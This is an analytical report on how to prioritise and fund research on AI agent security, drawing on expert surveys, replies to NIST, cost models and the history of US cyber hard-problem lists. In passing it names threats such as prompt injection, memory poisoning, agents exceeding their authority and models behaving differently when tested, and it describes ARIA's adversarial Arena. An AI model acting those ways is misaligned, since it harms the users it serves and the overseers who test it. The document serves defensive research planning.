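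A low tractability rating reflects doubt that $10 million would be enough, not a belief that the problem can't be solved. Supply-chain integrity scored 3.00, the neutral point of the scale, and access control scored slightly lower. A $100 million programme could still be worth more per dollar than anything in the top 15, but the survey didn't cover larger sums.

A small grant is unlikely to deliver a general solution soon. Organisations that use agents can still apply the partial controls they have, such as removing the payment agent's tool for editing records, which requires no research.

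### How far to trust the scores

Many scores depend on very few people. All three experts who rated the importance of the top-ranked area gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. Prompt injection would have risen from 51st to about 37th if one of its four raters had scored it one point more favourably on each statement.

The score for monitoring agents is more reliable, but not precise. Even if its nine raters were a random sample of experts, the margin of error would be about three points either way, which is wide enough to include the scores of all the other areas in the top 15. The survey is decent evidence that monitoring agents is a promising area, but weak evidence that it is more promising than the area in tenth place.

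Multiplying the ratings is also questionable because the scale is ordinal, so a 5 is higher than a 4 by an unknown amount. An area rated 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15, while an area rated 4 for both scores 16. But if each step in importance means three times as much harm prevented, and each step in tractability means twice as much progress, the first area is worth one and a half times as much as the second. Cox's criticism of risk matrices applies here too, because a five-point scale can't show that one problem is a hundred times as large as another.

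The numbers also measure how strongly respondents agree, not how much harm they expect a solution to prevent. Someone who is certain that a solution would reduce severe harm by a fifth could answer "strongly agree", and so could someone who expects a reduction of nine tenths. The tractability statement may favour evaluation research in particular, because it refers to "measurable" progress, which researchers who build measurements can easily show.

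Each area had different raters, most of whom work in the field they rated. They may overrate their own subject, or know its difficulties better than outsiders do. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the responses were anonymous. If experts on evaluation are more generous than experts on hardware security, evaluation will rank higher for that reason alone. A better design would have every respondent compare a few areas outside their own field, so that analysts could correct for strict and generous raters.

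O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional and describe the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the list of 105. The ratings also predate the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed some experts' minds.

### Research priorities in the replies to NIST

The March 2026 replies to NIST's request for information contain more recent opinions specifically about agents. NIST asked where research should focus, but that question was not among the nine it told respondents with limited time to answer first. A respondent's silence on research therefore does not mean they thought it unimportant.

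The Frontier Model Forum (2026) listed five areas without ranking them. Mallah's *NIST RFI Response* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, gives a numbered list. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models by some of the same researchers. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* for the Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 research organisations.

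| Reply | Research it asks for |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Managing access to tools; interactions among agents; resistance to prompt injection; reliability in high-stakes uses; evaluation of agents |
| Mallah | Measuring unplanned behaviour in groups of agents; detecting models that behave differently when tested; undoing actions; reliable shutdown; identity checks between agents |
| Princeton University | Errors that build up over long sessions; training for reliability; live warning signs of failure; reliability of groups of agents |
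| Greenstadt and colleagues | Guardrails that withstand attackers who use self-learning agents; failures that spread between agents; ways to verify whether one is dealing with an agent |

All four replies include a request for research on systems with several agents. Respondents to the 2025 survey also rated this highly, placing every area in that category in the top 30. This agreement is some evidence that the subject deserves funding, but it doesn't show that groups of agents cause large losses. Mallah ranks the subject first because nobody has a validated way to predict or detect the behaviour of such groups.

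Prompt injection gets less attention than its reputation as the top threat would suggest. The Frontier Model Forum calls it unsolved and asks NIST to consider investing in research that attacks highly realistic copies of working systems. Mallah describes it as a threat but leaves it off his list of research priorities. As in the invented example, research on the biggest threat may not be the best use of the next grant, though Mallah doesn't give that as his reason.

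Mallah also gives NIST a separate list of priorities: protocols for shutdown and containment, then standards for undoing actions, then identity checks. His top research problem, measuring groups of agents, isn't on that list. The difference makes sense because NIST is good at writing standards, and how much funding raises the chance of success depends on who spends it as well as on the problem.

Researchers at Princeton University studied how agents fail when no one is attacking them. They ran each task five times and measured whether an agent behaved consistently, coped with small changes and could tell when it was likely to fail. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Confidence estimates and safety did improve, which the researchers attribute to developers having trained for them. If they are right,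 research on consistency could succeed because few people have tried it, though consistency might also be harder to train for.

The Technology Policy Institute found that other respondents repeatedly asked for shared resources for researchers. Google requested benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin requested a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standard format for reporting near misses, such as attacks that a control blocked. It also suggests measuring how far an agent drifts from its authorised purpose, and setting "risk budgets" that limit its total exposure over a long task. The payment company's yearly cap on transfers to new accounts limits total exposure in a similar way.

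The AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum would benefit if public money paid to fix a weakness in their products, and research organisations would benefit from more research funding. Their requests may still be right, but none of the four replies in the table estimates how much loss a solution would prevent or how likely the research is to succeed. A funder can use the replies to identify problems to consider, but needs those estimates to divide a budget among them.

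### When measurement is worth more than a defence

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because the person making it learned something first. Information has no value in this sense if no possible result would change the decision.

Suppose nobody has measured how much memory-poisoning attacks cost, and the $200 million in the example is a weighted average of a 75% chance that they cost almost nothing and a 25% chance that they cost $800 million a year. A funder with $10 million can award the grant now or pay for a study first.

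| | Attacks cost almost nothing (75%) | Attacks cost $800m (25%) | Average yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund memory research now | $0 | $80m | $20m |
| Study first, then choose | $6m, from research on hidden instructions | $80m | $24.5m |

The study raises the expected benefit by $4.5 million a year because it prevents the funder from spending $10 million on a problem that hardly exists. If the study costs $1 million, it returns $4.50 per dollar, more than twice as much as the best defence in the ranking.

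A study of hidden instructions would help much less with this choice. If it showed that the loss was $800 million or $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion, the expected benefit of the grant would be $4.8 million or $7.2 million. Both are far below the $20 million for memory, so the funder would make the same decision.

These calculations assume that the study always gives the right answer and takes no time. Suppose instead that it delays the grant by a year, and that any solution will be obsolete by some fixed date. Waiting is then better only if a solution found without delay would have been useful for more than about five and a half years. Otherwise the funder does better to fund the memory research at once, perhaps with a small first payment while the study runs.

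Measurement can also inform many decisions at once. A good estimate of how often memory attacks succeed would help companies set limits on their agents, insurers set prices, and funders choose projects. Measurement is most useful where current figures are poor. Researchers at Princeton University found that wrong answers and ambiguous tasks in benchmarks systematically distort measurements of reliability, especially of whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. They want NIST to standardise the tests and help ensure the quality of benchmarks.

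A measurement doesn't stop attacks unless somebody acts on it. A better benchmark would be scientifically interesting, but it wouldn't reduce the risk if companies kept using the same agents and funders kept paying for the same research. A proposal for measurement research should therefore name the decision it could change and the result that would change it.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

A ranking shows where money would do the most good, but not who would be willing to spend it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a single company should spend to protect itself. Let v be the probability of a loss without extra spending, L the size of the loss, and S(z, v) the probability after the company spends z. The net benefit is:

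**[v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

A company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each further dollar helps less than the one before. For the two families of functions they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the spending.

Suppose the payment company had no payment cap and faced an expected loss of $120,000 a year. Spending z dollars a year on security would reduce that loss to 120,000/(1 + z/10,000) dollars, so the first $10,000 would halve it.

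| Yearly spending | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| $25,000 | $34,000 | $59,000 |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| $100,000 | $11,000 | $111,000 |

Total cost is lowest when the company spends about $25,000 on security, well below the 37% limit of $44,000. Beyond $25,000, extra security costs more than it saves, so the company minimizes its total cost by accepting some residual risk, even when it could buy more protection.

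The 37% limit doesn't always hold. *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) constructs a case that meets the original assumptions but in which the optimal spending is half of the expected loss. Under slightly looser assumptions, optimal spending can approach the whole expected loss. This could matter for research, since most of the value of solving prompt injection may come only with a complete solution. But no version of the model justifies spending more than the expected loss.

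### Why one company underfunds shared research

Under the 37% limit, the payment company should spend no more than about $3,600 a year to further reduce its expected loss of $9,800. It could not justify a $10 million research project, even one certain to succeed. But if 10,000 companies each had the same expected loss, a complete solution would save them $98 million a year. The project would pay for itself in less than two months, although no single company has a reason to fund it.

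The companies could share the cost, at $1,000 each. But anyone can use a published defence, so each company would do better still if the others paid. Keeping the defence secret wouldn't solve this, because other researchers need to attack it before anybody can trust it. Research is also risky. A large funder can support 20 projects and expect a few to succeed, whereas a company that can afford a share in only one will probably get nothing.

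The company would also spend more if it counted other people's losses. If total losses were three times its own, the best amount in the spending example would be $50,000 a year, twice what it would choose counting only its own.

A model developer has a stronger reason to invest in security than its customers do, because it can sell a more secure model to all of them. But it will recover the cost only if customers can recognise better security and will pay for it. Better security is hard to recognise when the same model gets different scores in different tests, so better measurement would help here too. Greenstadt and colleagues say that security routinely comes "a distant second" to what a product can do, and they ask NIST to find incentives for industry to build security in from the start.

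Mallah considers clear legal liability the most effective way to get organisations to adopt security practices. Liability would make companies count other people's losses, so in the example it could raise the payment company's spending from $25,000 towards $50,000. It would do less for shared research, because a company liable for every loss its own agent caused would still gain only a small part of the benefit from a defence that 10,000 companies could use. Funding for shared research is therefore most likely to come from governments, charities and groups of companies acting together.

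## How lists of hard problems have guided research funding

Since the 1990s, US government agencies have used lists of unsolved computer security problems to plan research. Some problems have stayed on the lists for almost 30 years. People who worked on the early lists say the lists helped win money for the problems on them, but their testimony is most of the evidence that the lists affected spending.

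### The first two lists

The INFOSEC Research Council brought together the main US government sponsors of information-security research, including the Department of Defense, the CIA, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). According to its *Hard Problem List* (2005), the council wrote its first list in 1997 and published a draft in 1999, though later accounts date the first list to 1995 or 1996. The first list had nine "functional" problems, such as detecting intruders, and three design problems: assembling secure systems from separate parts, developing software that people have strong reasons to trust, and measuring security.

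For the 2005 list, the council chose eight problems that mattered to government work and were unlikely to be solved within five to ten years "without aggressive concerted research". In the formula for ranking research, these problems have a low chance of being solved without the grant. The criterion does not measure how much a grant would raise that chance.

Each 2005 entry included ways to measure progress. For measuring the security of a whole organisation, the council endorsed a Computing Research Association goal that, within 10 years, people should be able to manage information-security risk with numbers at least as well as they manage financial risk. The association had gathered 50 experts in 2003 to choose such goals, according to *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*. The council warned that the comparison with finance had serious pitfalls, because changing one bit in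 a program can make a very secure system completely insecure.

### The 2025 list

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, sponsored a new list. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it as the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025). The ten problems are:

1. risk assessment and trust
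2. secure development
3. secure composition, or building secure systems from separate parts
4. supply chains
5. economic incentives
6. how people interact with systems
7. the origin of information, social media and disinformation
8. computers that control physical equipment
9. AI
10. operational security, which includes detecting attacks and recovering from them

The committee wanted well-defined problems whose solution would make systems significantly safer. It left out merely interesting problems, such as new encryption algorithms, and problems with causes outside computing, such as the international politics behind ransomware. Unlike the council, it included problems of policy and incentives. The committee collected candidates from its members, outside experts and the earlier lists, according to the National Academies. It gave heavy weight to the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, past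 incidents, and effects on essential services such as electricity. It kept the list short because people can't act on a long one. Like the replies to NIST, the list includes no estimate of how much progress a given sum would buy.

Every entry has the same five fields. The entry on AI shows how they work:

| Field | Main points of the entry on AI |
|---|---|
| The problem | Criteria for protecting AI systems are at an early stage, and much training data is unreliable |
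| Why it matters | Developers want to use AI where people must be able to trust it |
| What makes it hard | Nobody can guarantee that a neural network will never do a particular thing; instructions and data enter by the same path |
| Where things stand | AI works well in many advisory roles, but there are no agreed security foundations |
| What is needed | Models that people can audit, and guardrails outside the model |

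The format is useful for explaining a problem to someone who controls a budget. But it lacks the field for measuring progress that the 2005 entries had, so a reader in 2035 will find it harder to judge whether the problem has shrunk.

### Why security is hard to measure

The payment company faces the first problem on the list, risk assessment and trust, whenever it tries to bound its losses. The National Academies find few security metrics that are reliable, repeatable and predictive. An engineer can check the calculated strength of a rope by pulling on one, but no comparable test shows how well a computer system will resist its next attacker.

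Tests from the outside can miss what happens inside a system. It may remember earlier inputs, respond differently to the same input, or contain logic that no test triggers. Attacks also don't occur at random, and systems that share a hidden component can fail together. Customers often have to rely on the seller's claims, perhaps with some red-team testing, which is expensive and covers only part of the system. Some licences forbid customers to assess the system themselves.

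The committee mainly recommends letting evaluators see inside systems and rewarding sellers who provide evidence. In their chapter on measuring progress, the National Academies go further and conclude that testing an opaque system will not give reliable results about its security. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the payment company's 840 clean tests do bound the success rate of attacks like those tested.

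Inspecting a system's internals also helps less with AI than with ordinary software. The committee acknowledges in its entry on AI that nobody can reliably predict a neural network's behaviour, even with access to every parameter. Inspecting the payment agent would mostly help with the software around the model, such as the permissions and the payment cap.

Poor measurement also gives sellers less reason to invest in security, including in better ways to measure it. But even a narrow measurement can change what people do. For years, administrators made users choose complicated passwords and change them often, because they believed that a password could be secure or easy to use but not both. Researchers then found in tests that longer passphrases could be both secure and memorable, which led NIST to change its guidance. A study of how often people notice a false payment could be similarly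 useful to companies with payment agents, and it could be done without a general theory of security.

### Which problems lasted

The table compares the lists by subject, because their compilers changed the names and boundaries of many problems.

| Subject | First list | 2005 | 2025 | Situation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few reliable metrics |
| Building secure systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Newer programming languages prevent some kinds of flaw |
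| Detecting attacks and responding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most companies can't practically recover from a catastrophic failure |
| Secure communication channels | Yes | No | No | Largely solved as a research problem, though people still make mistakes in using the solutions |
| Denial of service (flooding a service so that nobody can use it) | Yes | Part of a broader entry | No separate entry | Large providers can cope, but small ones often can't |
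| Managing identities | Part of a broader entry | Yes | No separate entry | Two-factor login is widely available, but controlling access to shared data is still difficult |
| Misuse by insiders | No separate entry | Yes | No separate entry | Still a risk |
| Economic incentives | No | Outside its scope | Yes | Suppliers are seldom liable |
| AI | No | No | Yes | No agreed security foundations |

All three design problems from 1997 have close counterparts on the 2025 list. The committee's findings on metrics suggest that managing security risk as effectively as financial risk, a goal set for 2015, is still out of reach.

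A problem's absence from a later list is weak evidence that anyone solved it. The council warned against reading its omissions that way, since it had sometimes replaced a broad problem with its hardest part. The same name can also refer to different problems. In 2005, "information provenance" meant tracking where data came from in very large systems, but the 2025 entry with those words in its title is mostly about fake images and disinformation. The older meaning is more relevant to agents, because a system like CaMeL depends on labels that record where each value came from.

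Anyone who picks the hardest problems should expect many to last, so their persistence doesn't prove that research on them failed. Problems may also persist because good research goes unused. The council reported in 2005 that very few organisations had installed experimental systems that could detect many attacks older systems missed.

The committee found that developers adopt security techniques that are easy to use and make them more productive straight away. Safer programming languages such as Rust spread partly for this reason. Developers might not adopt an agent defence that halves the number of tasks the agent completes, however well it performs in attack tests.

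### Whether the lists changed spending

The INFOSEC Research Council called its first list influential in shaping research strategies, but it was judging its own work. The National Academies were explicitly asked to assess how the earlier lists had influenced investment. They relied mainly on people involved with the lists, who said that individual programme officers had used the lists to defend funding for a listed problem.

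They also note that the Department of Homeland Security drew directly on both lists for its 2009 research roadmap. The roadmap contains research agendas for 11 hard problem areas, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Roadmap for Cybersecurity Research*. This is good evidence that the lists influenced a later plan. Neither the roadmap nor the testimony shows how much funding shifted, or whether the agencies would have funded the same work anyway.

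The second question is especially hard because the council's members were the funders. If an agency already planned to study insider threats, it could help put them on the list and then cite the list to justify its plan. Spending on the listed problem would rise even if the list had no effect.

A better test would compare listed problems with similar unlisted ones. For example, if yearly spending on listed problems rose from $40 million to $60 million after publication, while spending on the unlisted ones rose from $40 million to $55 million, the list might explain about $5 million of the $20 million increase. Even that estimate could be too high, because researchers have an incentive to describe existing projects in the list's terms. An analyst would need to read the proposals to see whether the work had changed or only its description.

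A list could also be useful without shifting any funding, for instance by helping agencies avoid paying for the same work twice. Showing this would require records of how the agencies coordinated their projects.

The 2025 list may have less direct influence on budgets, since an advisory committee wrote it and the council is now dormant. The committee suggests that university researchers use the list to find partners in fields such as law and economics, and that companies use it to plan joint research with universities. Funding agencies could use it to choose both practical and exploratory projects. Government buyers could reward suppliers who disclose more evidence about their products. The suggestions are sensible, but the committee doesn't propose a budget or assign any organisation to coordinate the work.

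### Current programmes for agent security

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let agents deal securely with agents they have no reason to trust. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to 18 months, with possible renewal.

ARIA divides the work into four steps. A tool first turns a user's vague wishes into a security policy. The agents then negotiate a shared policy, design a procedure that enforces it, and produce a report to convince each side that the procedure ran correctly. For example, the payment agent and a supplier's agent might agree on how to confirm a new bank account without seeing the rest of each other's records.

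The first step could also help with deciding which permissions a request needs and writing the policies that CaMeL enforces, two problems that affect single agents. But ARIA expects its work on tools to focus on the middle two steps. It is open to agents that follow fixed rules, use mathematical proofs, or learn from training. In mid-2027 it plans to consider more support for the most promising teams.

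ARIA will test the results in a competition called the Arena, with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Agents will get separate scores for completing their tasks and for obeying their security policies. Some entrants will only attack, trying to make other agents break their policies. The ARIA programme page describes a small economy in a physical space, where agents will make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* now gives early 2027.

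ARIA has also opened a rolling call with the same range of grants. It reviews applications in quarterly batches, and one cutoff was 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

The US initiative is mostly about standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines, open protocols for agents, and NIST's own research on agent identity and security evaluations. NIST states no budget for it and doesn't describe it as a source of grants. The NSF contributes through a programme that invests in the security of open-source software, including agent protocols.

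The NSF is also funding early work on what could become another list. It awarded the National Academies $250,000 for a workshop and paper on a research agenda for securing AI, according to NSF's *EAGER* award record. If the paper includes a measure of progress for each problem, later readers will be able to check how much progress has been made as well as whether the problem is still listed.

### Possible gaps in funding

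The next table sets the work that ARIA, NIST and the NSF describe against the unsolved problems that recur in the inventories for agents.

| Unsolved problem | ARIA | NIST and the NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Partly, through protection against manipulation during negotiations | Not named |
| Delegated authority and identity | Tools that turn a user's wishes into a policy | Research on agent identity |
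| Poisoned long-term memory | Not named | Not named |
| Outside tools and components | Not named | Security of open-source software and agent protocols |
| Interactions among agents | The main subject | Identity checks between agents |
| Detecting and attributing harmful actions | Partly, through reports on whether a procedure ran correctly | Not named |
| Undoing harmful actions | Not named | Not named |
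| Agents that exceed their authority without an attack | Partly, through the Arena's security scores | Not named |
| Measuring security | The Arena | Security evaluations |

These three funders most clearly support research on interactions among agents, which was also a priority in the 2025 expert survey and the replies to NIST. Their support is least visible for research on poisoned memory and on undoing harmful actions.

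That doesn't show that either problem lacks money. The UK AI Security Institute, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund also support research on AI, and developers do unpublished work on their own products. A funder should ask these organisations what they already pay for before treating a blank in the table as neglect.

The answer could change its decision. In the invented ranking, memory research came first partly because others spent only $5 million a year on it. If they spent $50 million, the same grant might raise the chance of a solution by two percentage points instead of 20. The grant's yearly benefit would fall from $2 to $0.20 per dollar, and memory research would rank last.

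### What a funder would have to publish

A funder can show that a project produced a better defence without showing that residual risk fell. Suppose 10,000 companies each face 60 attacks a year, and 1% of the attacks succeed. Research then produces a defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1%, but only 30% of the companies install it.

| Situation | Attacks per year | Average success rate | Successful attacks per year |
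|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 600,000 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 30% of companies use the defence | 600,000 | 0.73% | 4,380 |
| The same, but attacks have doubled | 1,200,000 | 0.73% | 8,760 |
| Attacks have doubled and nobody uses the defence | 1,200,000 | 1% | 12,000 |

If the funder published only the laboratory result, readers might think that risk had fallen by 90%. If attacks doubled and the funder published only the total number of successes, the research would look like a failure, although it prevented 3,240 successful attacks a year. To let outsiders work out what happened, the funder would have to publish:

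- how much it spent on each problem, before and after making it a priority
- the attack success rate with and without the defence, against attackers who know how it works and have a stated amount of time
- how much ordinary work the agent still completes
- what share of agents in use have the defence
- how many attacks a fixed group of organisations faces each year, what share they detect, and how much they lose
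- which projects failed

The Science of Security lablets, a group of US research centres, offer a precedent for part of this. They chose five hard problems partly because better measurement and scientific methods seemed likely to help with them. CPS-VO's *SoS Hard Problems* includes a 2015 update on how the centres' research had advanced each problem. This update covers the first stage, research progress, but outsiders would still need figures on adoption and losses.

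ARIA's Arena could provide some of the test results, since ARIA plans to publish the leading agents, the best attackers and key measurements every quarter. But ARIA may also add or retire challenges each quarter, so a higher score could reflect easier challenges. ARIA also plans to enter its own baseline agent and baseline team of attackers. If it kept both unchanged and ran them in every round, the baseline agent's results against new attackers would show how much attacks had improved, and new agents' results against the baseline attackers would show whether those agents had at least kept up with known methods.

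The figures on real attacks are the hardest to get because they are in companies' private logs. A funder could pay a few hundred companies to plant the same test attacks every year, count the real ones they find, and report both numbers along with their losses. The payment company already collects most of this for its own risk calculation.
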